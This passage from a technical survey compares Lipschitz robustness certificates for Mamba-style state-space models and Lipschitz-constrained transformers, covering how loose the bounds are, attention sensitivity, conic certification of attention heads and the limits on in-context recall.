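With the fixed range, the additive bound is tighter only for about the first 8 steps. With softplus, the additive bound is looser at every sequence length, and the certified floors are as small as $10^{-21}$, too small to help. The log scale therefore solves the problem of sequence length.

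The certificates are still far too loose to be useful in practice. To certify that an output moves by less than 0.01, $\delta$ would have to be about $10^{-9}$, which is below the relative precision of the 32-bit numbers these models normally use. Humphries and Midgley also searched for damaging perturbations by gradient ascent on four stretches of unseen data, at lengths from 10 to 5,000. The certificates were 306,000 to 3.2 million times the largest changes the search found. Dividing the certificates by these ratios gives measured sensitivities roughly between 2 and 60. These sensitivities grew by a factor of 1.4 to 7.3 from the shortest to the longest sequences, partly because a longer sequence has more positions at which to look for a large change.

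### Where the looseness arises

To locate the slack, Humphries and Midgley compared the certified bound after each stage with the largest change that random perturbations produced there. Random perturbations are weaker than a gradient search, so these ratios overstate the looseness. For the first block of the fixed-range model they were:

| Stage | Certified bound ÷ largest change found | Added factor |
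|---|---|---|
| Input to the recurrence | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Input weights $b$ | 134 | 16 |
| Equilibria $c$ | 537 | 4 |
| States $x$ | 15,400 | 29 |
| Readout | 324,000 | 21 |
| Gate and final linear map | 46.5 million | 144 |

The constant in the theorem can account for at most a factor of about 2 to 3 of this. Nearly every stage multiplies the bound because the certificate takes the worst case for each quantity separately. At the gate, for example, it combines the largest possible readout with the largest possible gate value, although the same input determines both. In the final map it adds absolute values over 128 channels, so changes in different channels cannot cancel.

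A bound for a given input is much tighter, because the states, equilibria and timescales along the run are known. Humphries and Midgley replaced the worst-case distance $2M$ with the actual distance between state and equilibrium and followed the perturbation through the block. For $\delta$ up to $10^{-4}$, the resulting bound was at most 12.7 times the largest sensitivity that the gradient search found. This suggests that the certificate is loose mostly because it covers every possible input at once, and that the method for following a perturbation is reasonably good.

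A certified radius needs only a bound near a given input, so the local bound looks like the better starting point for applications, though it must be recomputed for every input. It also makes the log scale unnecessary, because once $\tau(t)$ is known, a small difference and a small ratio give the same information. Leaving out the log-timescale part changed the local bound by at most 0.034%.

### What the theorem does not cover

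Each certificate covers one block, starting from its normalized input. Chaining the two blocks would require a bound for the normalization between them. The normalization amplifies a change by at most 3.9 at the inputs in the data, but by about 653 at an input whose features are all equal. Multiplying 653 by the certificates of the two fixed-range blocks gives more than $3\times10^{16}$. The experiments do not include a released language model.

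Released Mamba models use a slightly different step as well. Gu and Dao describe the exact one, called a zero-order hold, because it treats the input as constant during each step. The code for Mamba and Mamba-2 replaces the factor $(1-a)/\lambda$ in front of the input with $\tau$, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, explain. The new state is still a weighted average, but with the equilibrium multiplied by

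$$\frac{\lambda\tau}{1-e^{-\lambda\tau}}$$

This factor is 1.05 at $\lambda\tau=0.1$ and 5.03 at $\lambda\tau=5$. It has no upper limit, so Humphries and Midgley's version of the theorem for this step requires a maximum timescale, but still no minimum. In the example with $\rho=0.01$ and $\lambda\tau$ at most 0.1, the bound rises from 0.0201 to 0.0317.

The theorem does not cover Mamba-3, the newest version. Its state is complex-valued, and each step shrinks the state and rotates it by an angle computed from the input. This lets the model solve parity, which Mamba-2 cannot. A rotation is not a weighted average, and small errors in the angle can accumulate. If the state barely decays, two runs whose angles differ by 0.001 radians at every step are one radian apart after 1,000 steps. A bound that holds for every sequence length would therefore probably need a minimum decay rate. Mamba-3 computes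 its decay rate from the input too, but Lahoti and colleagues found that a rate independent of the input performs about as well, so requiring a minimum might not reduce accuracy much. It could still make parity harder over long sequences, as contraction does for RENs.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. At $\delta=10^{-6}$, 32-bit rounding errors can exceed the certified change of the state in about half of the cells. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the slowest decay factors round to exactly 1, so the computed step is no longer the weighted average that the proof needs.

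### Input-to-state stability

Input-to-state stability is a weaker property than a Lipschitz bound. It requires that the effect of the starting state die out and that the largest input so far limit the size of the state. In *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025) give sufficient conditions for it in continuous-time selective models, $x'=Ax+Bu$, where selection chooses $A$ and $B$ at each moment. They treat the signal that chooses the matrices as separate from the input $u$ that drives the state, although in Mamba both come from the same token.

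The main condition is a common storage function. There must be a single matrix $Q(t)$, bounded above and bounded away from zero, and a rate $\delta>0$ (not the perturbation size above) with

$$Q'+QA+A^{*}Q\preceq-2\delta Q$$

for every $A$ that selection can produce. The norm of $B$ must also stay below some constant $\beta$. With $Q=I$, the proof takes one line. The inequality gives $|x|'\le-\delta|x|+\beta|u|$, and therefore

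$$|x(t)|\le e^{-\delta t}|x(0)|+\frac{\beta}{\delta}\max_{s\le t}|u(s)|$$

The same storage function works for every choice of $A$, so the stored energy cannot rise when selection switches from one $A$ to another. This rules out the divergence in the example with $A_1$ and $A_2$.

How easily Mamba meets the condition depends on how time is measured. If each step lasts for its timescale $\tau(t)$, every cell decays at its fixed rate $\lambda$, so $Q=I$ satisfies it with $\delta$ equal to the smallest $\lambda$. If every token takes one unit of time, the decay rate is $\lambda\tau(t)$, and a uniform $\delta$ again requires a positive lower bound on the timescale.

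Input-to-state stability limits how large the state can get, but not how much it changes when the input changes. The theorem allows the timescale to jump from 0.01 to 5 when the input reaches 1. A tiny change in the input can then make the cell forget nearly everything, so no Lipschitz bound holds.

### A training penalty without a guarantee

Zubić and Scaramuzza also turned a related condition, passivity, into a training penalty. Passivity requires that the stored energy never rise by more than $u^{\top}y$ per step. For each token, this becomes a matrix inequality in the coefficients Mamba has just computed, and the penalty is the amount by which the inequality fails. They added the penalty to the Mamba branch of a forecasting model that also has an attention branch, and trained the model on seven datasets, including electricity use, road traffic and weather, with four forecast lengths each.

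The average violation fell in all 28 cases, from 0.0358 to 0.0029 overall, and the forecasting error hardly changed (0.385815 against 0.385804). But the largest eigenvalue of the matrices, which must be zero or less for passivity, fell only from 2.60 to 1.90, so the trained models have no certificate, as Zubić and Scaramuzza acknowledge.

The penalty also did not make the forecasts more robust. When the researchers corrupted the test inputs with noise, spikes, gaps and other disturbances, the error was 0.70809 with the penalty and 0.70808 without it, although the penalty still kept the violations lower and the states slightly smaller. Zubić and Scaramuzza suggest that the rest of the network compensates for the difference, which fits with the model giving the Mamba branch only about 31% of the weight. Passivity may also be the wrong target because it does not limit gain, so even a layer that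 multiplies its input by 100 is passive.

### Mamba inside a predictive controller

*Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (Cevaal, de Jong and Lazar, April 2026) used Mamba as the predictor in model predictive control, with a horizon of 10 steps. The controller brought a simulated oscillator to rest from all 100 random starting points. It then followed a reference signal with an average error of 0.066, compared with 0.072 for an LSTM (an older recurrent network with gates) of similar size. Each decision took 0.018 seconds with Mamba and 0.2 seconds with the LSTM, which is longer than the 0.1 seconds between commands. The Mamba controller also worked on a physical laboratory device.

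These results do not prove that the control loop is stable. Cevaal and colleagues point to a stability theorem for predictive control that applies if the predictor is Lipschitz and its errors stay in proportion to the size of its inputs. They sketch how to get a Lipschitz bound for Mamba. The activation functions are Lipschitz, the exponential in the decay factor is Lipschitz on any bounded interval, and the recurrence keeps its state bounded when the decay rates are positive. The gate multiplies two signals, so, as with L2RU's gated linear units, both must be bounded. If $f$ and $g$ have Lipschitz constants $L_f$ and $L_g$ and never exceed $M_f$ and $M_g$ in size, then

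$$|f(x)g(x)-f(y)g(y)|\le(M_fL_g+M_gL_f)\,|x-y|$$

The sketch doesn't produce a number, and Cevaal and colleagues leave the full stability analysis to future work. Humphries and Midgley's block certificate takes much the same approach and shows how large that number can get. Their version for the released code's step would suit this controller, which uses the same step and a softplus timescale. The choice of scale would matter even over 10 steps, where the additive bound is already about 39 times looser in the softplus version of the order-book model. However, a certificate in the millions would probably be too loose for any stability test, so a bound restricted to the states and commands that the controller encounters seems more promising.

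## Transformers trained under a Lipschitz bound, and how their certificates compare

Attention, like Mamba's selection, multiplies quantities that all come from the input. Each pair of tokens produces a score, the softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights multiply values computed from the same tokens. A sensitivity bound for a transformer therefore needs a limit on the size of the tokens.

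### Why attention has no global bound

Take three tokens that are single numbers, $0$, $c$ and $-c$, and let each serve as its own query, key and value. The first output is

$$y_1=\frac{\sum_j e^{x_1x_j}\,x_j}{\sum_j e^{x_1x_j}}$$

At $x_1=0$ every score is zero, each token has weight $1/3$, and the output is 0. Now raise $x_1$ by a small $\varepsilon$. The first token is itself one of the averaged values, which adds $\varepsilon/3$. The scores of the other two tokens move to $c\varepsilon$ and $-c\varepsilon$, which shifts a weight of about $c\varepsilon/3$ onto $c$ and takes the same amount away from $-c$. That adds $2c^2\varepsilon/3$, so the sensitivity is

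$$\frac13+\frac{2c^2}{3}$$

At $c=10$ this derivative is 67. Raising the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to 5.76. Since $c$ can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant $L$ holds for all inputs.

Attention can amplify small input changes because each score is a product of two tokens. When the tokens are large, a small change in one produces a large change in the score, and the resulting shift in attention weights is applied to large values. The softmax does not cause this amplification. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the softmax output never changes by more than half as much as its input. The largest ratios measured on the attention scores of real language models were 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3, so the bound is tight.

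As one fix, *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* replaces the dot-product score with the negative squared distance between query and key, and uses the same matrix for both. In the example, the tokens $c$ and $-c$ have a score of $-c^2$, so distant tokens get almost no weight. The same sensitivity never exceeds 1.65 for any $c$.

### Bounds for tokens of limited size

If no token is longer than $r$, ordinary attention does have a finite bound. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, state one due to Castin and colleagues for a single head. With $A$ the matrix that turns two tokens into a score, $W_V$ the value matrix and $n$ the number of tokens, it reads

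$$L\le\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2r^4(4n+1)+n}$$

This grows with the square of the token length and the square root of the sequence length. For the three tokens above, it is 624.

Attention's sensitivity can actually grow with $\sqrt n$. Suppose every position attends to one token and copies it. Moving that token by 1 moves each of the $n$ outputs by 1, and so moves the output sequence by $\sqrt n$. An LTI core with a finite gain cannot do this as $n$ grows, because the total energy of its response to a single spike is bounded. Part of attention's higher bound therefore reflects a useful ability, copying one token to every position.

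The growth does stop eventually, because tokens of limited length have limited scores. If all scores lie between $-\|A\|r^2$ and $\|A\|r^2$, no token's weight can exceed $e^{2\|A\|r^2}/n$, and a single token loses influence as others join it. This leads to a bound that does not depend on length at all:

$$L\le\|W_V\|\,(1+3\|A\|r^2)\,e^{2\|A\|r^2}$$

With $\|A\|=\|W_V\|=1$ and tokens of norm 1, this bound is 30, which is tighter than the other formula for sequences longer than 58 tokens. With tokens of norm 10, the bound is about $10^{89}$, and by Meyer and colleagues' condition the $\sqrt n$ growth is tight up to roughly 70 billion tokens.

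They consider the restriction to bounded inputs insignificant in practice, since a model's finite vocabulary already bounds its inputs. Bounded inputs ensure that a Lipschitz bound exists, but its usefulness depends on $r$, which enters squared in one formula and exponentially in the other.

Bounds computed at a particular input do much better. Luo and colleagues describe one by Yudin and colleagues that uses the actual attention weights, collected in a matrix $P$ with rows $P_i$:

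$$L\le\|W_V\|\Big(\|P\|+2\|x\|^2\|A\|\max_i\big\|\mathrm{diag}(P_i)-P_iP_i^{\top}\big\|\Big)$$

The last factor, the sensitivity of the softmax at that input, is close to zero when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token. For the tokens $0$, $10$ and $-10$, the formula gives 134, twice the true sensitivity.

### Capping the weights during training

A designer can also build the transformer so that its tokens stay small. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model with 145 million parameters. It measures a token by its RMS norm (the root mean square of its entries) and a sequence by its largest token. Under this norm, averaging value vectors cannot amplify a change in them, so the bound does not grow with sequence length.

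They made four changes to the architecture.

- They divide the scores by the key dimension $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. A query and a key of RMS norm 1 have a dot product of at most $d$, so the scores stay between $-1$ and 1. Newhouse and colleagues prove that attention then has a Lipschitz bound of $\max\big(1,\|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)\big)$, which is 1 for inputs of norm at most 1. They multiply the output by $1/3$ because a change in a token changes its query, key and value together.
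- They replace the skip connection by a weighted average, $\frac{N-1}{N}x+\frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x)$, where $N$ is the number of such connections. If the block has bound 1, so does the average, at any depth. L2RU can keep its product of layer bounds below 2.72 by making each layer small, and the average does slightly better because it also shrinks $x$.
- They remove layer normalization, which standard transformers need for stable training.
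- They rescale the activation function so that its steepest slope is 1.

The weight matrices also need a limit, so after every training step Newhouse and colleagues push each one back below a chosen norm $\sigma_{\max}$. This works best with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known maximum norm. If each update has norm at most $\eta$ and weight decay multiplies the weights by $1-\lambda\eta$, the norm can never grow past $1/\lambda$, because at that point decay removes as much as an update can add. AdamW, a more common optimizer, has no such limit on its updates.

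Spectral normalization divides a matrix whose norm is too large by that norm, which also shrinks the singular values that were already small. Newhouse and colleagues designed a gentler method, spectral soft cap, which replaces each singular value $s$ by $p=s-\alpha s^3$ and then by $p+\alpha p^3$, using only matrix multiplications. With $\alpha=0.1$, a singular value of 1 falls by 2.7% and one of 0.1 by 0.0003%.

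In a test on small image classifiers, a network with a soft cap and a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 reached 45% accuracy, the same as an ordinary network with a bound of 7,619. It also lost accuracy more slowly as attacks on its inputs grew stronger.

### Accuracy under a small bound

A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character in Shakespeare's text correctly 60% of the time. Its loss of 1.29 was lower than the 1.47 of a larger published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully.

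Results on web text were much worse. The benchmark was the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a model of about GPT-2's quality as fast as possible.

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | only at the start | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Capped | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
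| Capped | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Capped | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 had a loss of 5.05, compared with 3.28 for the baseline. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 156 and 27 equally likely tokens, respectively. The last model matched the baseline but needed four times as much training text.

The Lipschitz bound of 10 is less informative about the loss in accuracy than it seems, because it comes mostly from a final step that multiplies all scores by 8. Dividing the scores by 8 would leave every prediction unchanged and reduce the bound to about 1.2. The 21.2% accuracy is therefore the accuracy of a network in which every weight matrix has norm 1.

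Such a network can hardly concentrate its attention on any one token. Its attention scores lie between $-1$ and 1, so one token can have at most $e^2\approx7.4$ times the weight of another, and among 1,000 tokens none can get more than 0.73% of the total. This limit probably explains part of the lost accuracy.

Newhouse and colleagues report a Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$ for a transformer in which no activation exceeds 160. A rough calculation from the published formulas shows how the bound gets so large. With every matrix at a norm of 16, an attention block can multiply the size of the activations by up to 4.5 and a feedforward block by up to 10.4, so the certified size grows to $10^{20}$ over 12 of each. Attention's bound is proportional to the square of that size, so the last attention block alone contributes a factor of $10^{40}$. Multiplying the bounds of all 24 blocks gives $10^{274}$,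 close to the reported figure. The certificate is almost certainly far too high, but Newhouse and colleagues did not search for damaging inputs, so the true sensitivity is unknown.

On web text, they report results for Lipschitz bounds of 10 and $10^{105}$ but none in between, so it is unclear how much accuracy a transformer could reach with a bound of 100 or 10,000.

LipsFormer, an earlier design for images, scores tokens by the cosine of the angle between query and key. The cosine requires dividing by the tokens' lengths, and a small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The bound contains the factor $\epsilon^{-1/2}$, which is 1,000 at the value Newhouse and colleagues used, $\epsilon=10^{-6}$. The official code sets $\epsilon=0$, which may rule out any finite bound. Replacing the dot product therefore helps little if the weights can grow freely and the normalization is nearly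 singular.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) lists many papers that use Lipschitz control to certify transformers, mostly for images. It also notes growing interest in which functions Lipschitz-constrained networks can approximate. An approximation theorem would show what a bounded transformer can represent, but the loss of accuracy on web text may also come from training.

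### Certifying one attention head at a time

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, starts from a trained attention head instead of changing the architecture. Ataei lets each token the head reads move within a small ball around its actual value, then looks for the largest value the output can take along a chosen direction, such as the one that raises one word's score relative to another's.

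A simple approach computes a range for each attention weight and each value, then combines the most favourable weights and values. These combinations can be impossible. For example, if moving a token raises its score and lowers its value, no input gives it both the highest weight and the highest value. The resulting error shrinks only in proportion to the size of the input change, so it remains a fixed share of the output's range however small the change is.

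Ataei's stronger certificate is a semidefinite program whose unknowns include the products of attention weights and token changes, so it can relate where the head attends to what it reads there. The softmax enters through the logarithm $t$ of each weight $a$. The program imposes $a\ge e^t$ exactly, because that condition is convex. The opposite condition, $a\le e^t$, is not convex, so the program replaces the exponential curve with a chord across the interval in which $t$ can lie. If the interval has width $w$, the chord exceeds the curve by at most a fraction $w^2/8$ of the largest weight in the interval. This bound is 0.7% at $w=0.24$ and 88% at $w=2.65$. Ataei proves that the total error falls with the square of the size of the token changes, and that this rate cannot be improved for this program.

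The test covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on five prompts of about 20 tokens. The table covers heads that read five tokens and shows the median gap between the certified value and the output at the worst input found, as a share of the output's range. The size of the input change is relative to the length of each token's vector, measured after normalization. CROWN is a standard verifier that replaces each operation with linear upper and lower bounds.

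| Size of change | Conic certificate | Simple ranges | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 20.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.2% | 1.9% | 21.3% | 18.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 23.3% | 63.6% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 26.9% | 217% |

When the token at the reading position stays fixed, Ataei can compute the exact worst case. The conic certificate differed from it by 0.4% of the range for changes of 0.2% and by 2.2% for changes of 1%.

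Accuracy falls rapidly because GPT-2's attention is itself very sensitive. A 1% change in the tokens can typically alter an attention weight by a factor of about 14. When weights change this much, several tokens may compete for the head's attention, and the bounds from all the methods become loose.

The conic program is slow. It takes a median of 22 seconds per head for 5 tokens, 115 for 9 and 382 for 13, while CROWN takes 0.02 seconds or less. Certifying all 144 heads along one direction each would take about 53 minutes for 5 tokens and 15 hours for 13. The size of the program's main matrix grows with the number of tokens. Ataei proposes a sparser program that would grow only linearly, but does not measure how much accuracy it loses.

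Ataei proves that the certification problem is NP-hard when the reading token and one other token can both vary within boxes. Once the score between them can move by an amount between 1.12 and 2, no efficient method can always get within 0.5% of the output's range, unless P = NP. An LTI core has no such limit, but the nonlinear networks in a deep state-space model reintroduce it.

### Why certificates loosen with depth

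Ataei's certificate extends only to the output of one attention head. The head's contribution adds linearly to the running sum that passes from layer to layer, but the next layer normalizes that sum before using it, and a feedforward network follows every attention layer. Certifying a whole transformer requires a bound on how errors pass through all of these steps.

A linear approximation misses part of a GPT-2 block's response. Ataei's theory predicts that the usual kind of verifier, such as CROWN, which bounds one operation at a time, overestimates this part by a median factor of 140. For changes of up to 0.1%, CROWN's measured bound was 1.3 to 2.3 times higher than predicted.

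Layer normalization shows why. It computes the variance of a token's 768 entries, which involves a sum of squares. If the token moves by a distance $\rho$, the squared changes in its entries add up to $\rho^2$. A method that treats each entry separately must allow every entry to change by $\rho$, so its total is $768\rho^2$.

Humphries and Midgley's Mamba certificate is loose for the same reason. A transformer would need something like the matrix that LipSSM passes between layers, but it would also have to account for the products inside attention. Ataei leaves that for future work.

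### The certificates side by side

The measured results for all of these methods differ in what they cover.

| Method | Inputs covered | Sequence length | Depth | Largest model tested | Looseness measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2RU | all | no effect | layer bounds multiply; the decoder compensates | 7,000 parameters in three connected models | not for a full model |
| LipSSM | all | no effect | one bound for the whole stack | two trained layers, 50 parameters | 1.7 to 9 |
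| R2DN | all | no effect | one recurrence around a deep network | 96 states, without a prescribed bound | none |
| Mamba | all, after normalization | no effect | one block only | two blocks of width 64 | 306,000 to 3.2 million |
| Capped transformer | all token sequences | no effect | bound of 10 at weight norm 1, $10^{264}$ at 16 | 145 million parameters | none |
| Conic certificate | a small ball around one input | slower to compute | one head only | 144 heads of GPT-2 small, separately | gap of 0.9% to 9.8% of the output's range |

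The certificates use different norms, so the same numerical bound means different things. The bounds for L2RU, LipSSM and R2DN measure changes over whole sequences, while the capped transformer's bound compares the largest change in any output token with the largest change in any input token, and all tokens may change at once.

LipSSM's certificate is loose partly because Yoshino and colleagues prescribed a generous limit. Certified recurrent models and certified transformers differ most in scale. The recurrent models have at most thousands of parameters, and the only certified model trained on web text is a transformer.

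### What a bound means for text

A certified radius covers any small change to the input vectors, but text changes one token at a time, and replacing a word moves its embedding by a fixed distance that is rarely small. Under Brau and colleagues' margin rule, a model with bound $L$ keeps its answer after a move of size $\delta$ if the winning score leads by more than $\sqrt2\,L\delta$. With $L=10$ and $\delta=1$, the rule requires a lead of more than 14.1.

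In a language model, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a lead of 14.1 makes the top answer 1.4 million times as likely as the second. A model that assigns 99.9% probability to one of two answers has a lead of 6.9, which certifies the answer against input changes of up to 0.49. Replacing $k$ words, each at distance 1, moves the input by $\sqrt k$, so certifying four replacements requires a lead of 28.

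The same rule applies to recurrent models and transformers, and it also gives the smallest Lipschitz constant that allows a required change in output. Suppose adding "not" should turn a 99.9% "yes" into a 99.9% "no". The difference between the two scores must then change by 13.8. If the edit moves the input by a distance of 1, the model needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 9.8, and a much lower bound would prevent it from responding properly to the added word. A single global bound also allows the same change in output for a harmless synonym at the same distance.

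For the transformer with a bound of 10, the limits are stricter. Its activations have RMS norm at most 1 and its final scores at most about 10, so with $V$ words in the vocabulary, the top-scoring word can lead by at most about $10\sqrt V$. Because the bound is also in RMS terms, certifying a move of size $\delta$ requires a lead of $10\sqrt{2V}\,\delta$, so no move larger than 0.71 can be certified, however confident the model is. Two perpendicular embeddings of norm 1 are 1.41 apart, twice that limit, and the embeddings of unrelated words are probably close to perpendicular.

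Listing the allowed replacements avoids distances altogether. For a single attention head, Ataei shows how to compute the exact worst case over such lists. Fix the reading token, so that each candidate for another token has a score $s$ and a value $h$. The output exceeds a number $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)>0$$

and each token contributes its own term to this sum. The best candidate for each token can therefore be chosen separately, and a search over $\lambda$ finds the maximum.

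In a small example, one token is fixed at $(e^s,h)=(1,\,0)$, a second can be either $(1,\,1)$ or $(3,\,0.6)$, and a third can be either $(1,\,-1)$ or $(2,\,0)$. At $\lambda=0.3$, the largest values of $e^s(h-\lambda)$ for the three tokens are $-0.3$, $0.9$ and $-0.6$. These sum to zero, so the worst case is 0.3. Checking all four combinations confirms this.

If the reading token also has alternatives, the search repeats for each of them. With 20 tokens and 10 candidates each, there are $10^{20}$ possible inputs, but the method needs only about 2,000 scores. The result is exact, but it covers only one head, and the replacements change the next layer's input in ways that a list of candidates for each token cannot describe.

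### Attention or a linear core

The case for attention is stronger than its lack of a global Lipschitz bound suggests. The softmax does not cause the problem, token norms are easy to limit, and bounds around a particular input can be tight to within a few percent for a single head. Newhouse and colleagues trained their capped models stably without layer normalization, whereas the same architecture without caps diverged. There is no evidence of how accurate recurrent models are on text under any small bound.

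Selection also removes much of the advantage of recurrence. Mamba needs bounded inputs for the same reason attention does, and both architectures look much better when each certificate covers a single input.

Linear cores have a clear advantage when the recurrence is fixed. Their gain doesn't depend on the size of the signal, so errors cannot compound the way they do in the capped transformer. In the reconstruction of the $10^{264}$ bound, replacing attention with linear cores of the same norm as the feedforward blocks would lower the total over all 24 blocks to $10.4^{24}$, or about $10^{24}$.

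The remaining $10^{24}$ would also be useless as a guarantee. A deep model of either kind gets a usable bound only if each layer has a norm close to 1 or the certificate tracks directions from layer to layer. Linear cores make tracking directions practical, since LipSSM already does it for plain layers. That is a good reason to prefer linear cores for a control system with a few layers and sensor inputs.

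For language, the evidence does not favour either transformers or linear recurrent models. The 21.2% accuracy of the tightly bounded transformer could come from attention that cannot focus, from the averaging in its skip connections, or from the small weights in its feedforward blocks. Only the first is specific to attention. Training an L2RU or LipSSM of similar size on the same web text, with the same bound in the same norm, would show how much of the accuracy loss a linear core avoids.

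## Recall from context and the capability gap with transformers

Language models often have to return something that appeared earlier in their input, such as a phone number from a list or the name of a function. This task, called in-context recall, is where recurrent models trail transformers most clearly. A transformer can search its record of earlier tokens when the question arrives, while a recurrent model has to answer from its state.

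Jelassi and colleagues documented the weakness in *Repeat After Me* (2024), which compared transformers and state-space models on copying text and looking up numbers in a phone book. According to *Beyond State Capacity*, they named Mamba's fixed state size as a main cause. A certified recurrent model could also fail because its recurrence does not depend on the input, or because its sensitivity bound rules out the response that recall needs. These three causes would need different remedies, respectively a larger state, selection and a looser bound.

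### How much a state can hold

A token from a vocabulary of 32,768 words carries 15 bits, so 1,000 tokens carry 15,000. A model that can repeat any such text from its state needs a different state for each text, so however it is trained, its state must hold at least 938 16-bit numbers.

Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, extends the count to imperfect recall. A text contains $n$ pairs of a key and a value, each value is a random word from a vocabulary of size $V$, and the model must return the value for one key. If it succeeds with probability $1-\varepsilon$, then by Fano's inequality its state holds at least $(1-\varepsilon)\log_2V-1$ bits about that value. The values are independent, so these amounts add up, and the total cannot exceed the $S$ bits in the state:

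$$n\le\frac{S}{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2V-1}$$

A state of 1,024 16-bit numbers can hold at most 1,310 key-value pairs if the model must recall values from a vocabulary of 32,768 with 90% accuracy. This limit holds whatever rule updates the state. A long enough text can contain more pairs than any fixed-size state can hold, so no fixed-state model can match a transformer's recall at every length.

Models in use fail far below this limit. *Beyond State Capacity* tested two Mamba-2 models, one of which has 8 billion parameters and 56 layers, with about a million numbers in each layer's state. At 16 bits per number, the states of all the layers total 940 million bits. The ten-digit numbers in a 150-entry phone book take up about 5,000 bits. Yet the model answered fewer than half of the questions about long phone books correctly, even though it read the question first and had to remember only one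 number.

### What a sensitivity bound allows and forbids

A gain bound alone does not limit how long a model can retain its input. For example, the shift register (or delay line) from the section on L2RU returns its input $T$ steps later with a gain of exactly 1 for every $T$.

A delay line that recalls inputs from $T$ steps ago needs $T$ states per channel, and no linear system can do this with fewer. If the input is any $T$ numbers followed by zeros, the next $T$ outputs must reproduce those numbers. These outputs depend only on the state when the zeros begin, and a linear map cannot recover $T$ independent numbers from fewer than $T$. If each token is written as 15 channels of plus or minus 1, remembering 1,000 tokens takes 15,000 states, one per bit. Memory by slow decay needs far fewer states, but the gain limit weakens what it recalls. A single decaying state with gain at most $\gamma$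 can return an input from $n$ steps ago at no more than about $\gamma/(2.7n)$ of its strength.

Recall also requires the model to search the stored entries for the one that matches a cue. Suppose the cues are vectors of length 1 that are at least 1.15 apart, and the stored answers come from a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1. For two inputs with different cues and possibly different tables, let $b$ be the distance between their entries for the second cue. The inputs are at least $\sqrt{1.15^2+b^2}$ apart and the correct answers at most $\sqrt2+b$ apart, so the distance between the answers is at most 1.6 times the distance between the inputs. If the cues are the same, the answers are no farther apart than the inputs.

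Kirszbraun's theorem shows that a function that meets a Lipschitz bound on some inputs can be extended to all inputs with the same bound. A function with a Lipschitz bound of 1.6 can therefore recall one answer perfectly from a table of any size, as long as the vectors have enough dimensions to keep the cues apart. The theorem proves only that such a function exists and does not give a way to build it as a recurrent model.

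A small bound does rule out sharp distinctions between similar cues. If the vectors for "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" are 0.1 apart and the two answers are $\sqrt2$ apart, every correct model has a Lipschitz constant of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt2}{0.1}\approx14$$

whatever its architecture.

A Lipschitz bound also limits how often a model can use the same entry. If a model answers $m$ questions about one entry, changing that entry by $\delta$ changes $m$ outputs by $\delta$ each, which moves the output sequence by $\sqrt m\,\delta$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. A model with a bound of 3 can therefore reproduce the full change in at most 9 answers, and one with a bound of 10 in at most 100. This limit depends on the choice of norm. Newhouse and colleagues use a norm for their capped transformers that measures only the largest change in any token, and in that norm repeated answers do not increase the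 required bound.

### Fixed recurrences and lookup by content

A bound that permits recall is of little use if the layers that are easiest to certify cannot recall. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, studied which parts of a model limit what it can learn from its context. Each sequence in their task has a hidden random vector $\theta$. At every step, the model sees a random vector $x$ and a response. The response is the product of $\theta$ with one of the $x$ vectors shown so far, plus noise. The model must predict the next response.

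Arda and colleagues add up the model's excess squared error over the best possible predictor. If the total grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, the average excess per step shrinks to zero. If it grows like $T$, the model stays worse than the best predictor by a constant amount per step on average.

When each response belongs to the $x$ vector shown with it, a one-layer recurrent model with a fixed transition has the lowest possible total error, to leading order, among all methods that weight past evidence only by its age. One-layer attention without the softmax has a total error at least 15% higher, even with the best window.

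When each response belongs to the $x$ vector from $K$ steps earlier, a recurrent layer can solve the task with a convolution that reaches back $K$ steps, storing $K$ vectors and a state of fixed size. An attention model of fixed depth needs a window on the order of $\sqrt T$ tokens to reach the same error rate. In a test where feedback arrived 16 steps late, Arda and colleagues looked for the smallest models that closed 80% of the gap between ignoring the history and predicting optimally. The transformer needed 5.2 times as much memory as Mamba-2.

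Both of these tasks suit time-invariant cores, since a fixed recurrence and a convolution are linear systems with constant coefficients. The picture changes when content determines which $x$ vector counts. Every $x$ now comes with one of $R$ keys, which are vectors with only about $\log R$ entries, and a response belongs to the last $x$ that carried the same key. The keys arrive in shuffled rounds, so the right $x$ can be anywhere from 1 to $2R-1$ steps back. Arda and colleagues prove limits on how many of the $R$ candidates a model of fixed depth can look up:

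| Type of model | Candidates it can look up |
|---|---|
| Recurrence with fixed transitions, or with gates that are affine functions of the input | a share that falls to zero as $R$ grows, at any width |
| Attention without the softmax | a share that falls to zero as $R$ grows, at any width |
| Recurrence with sigmoid gates in its first layer | at most in proportion to its total state size times $\log R$ |
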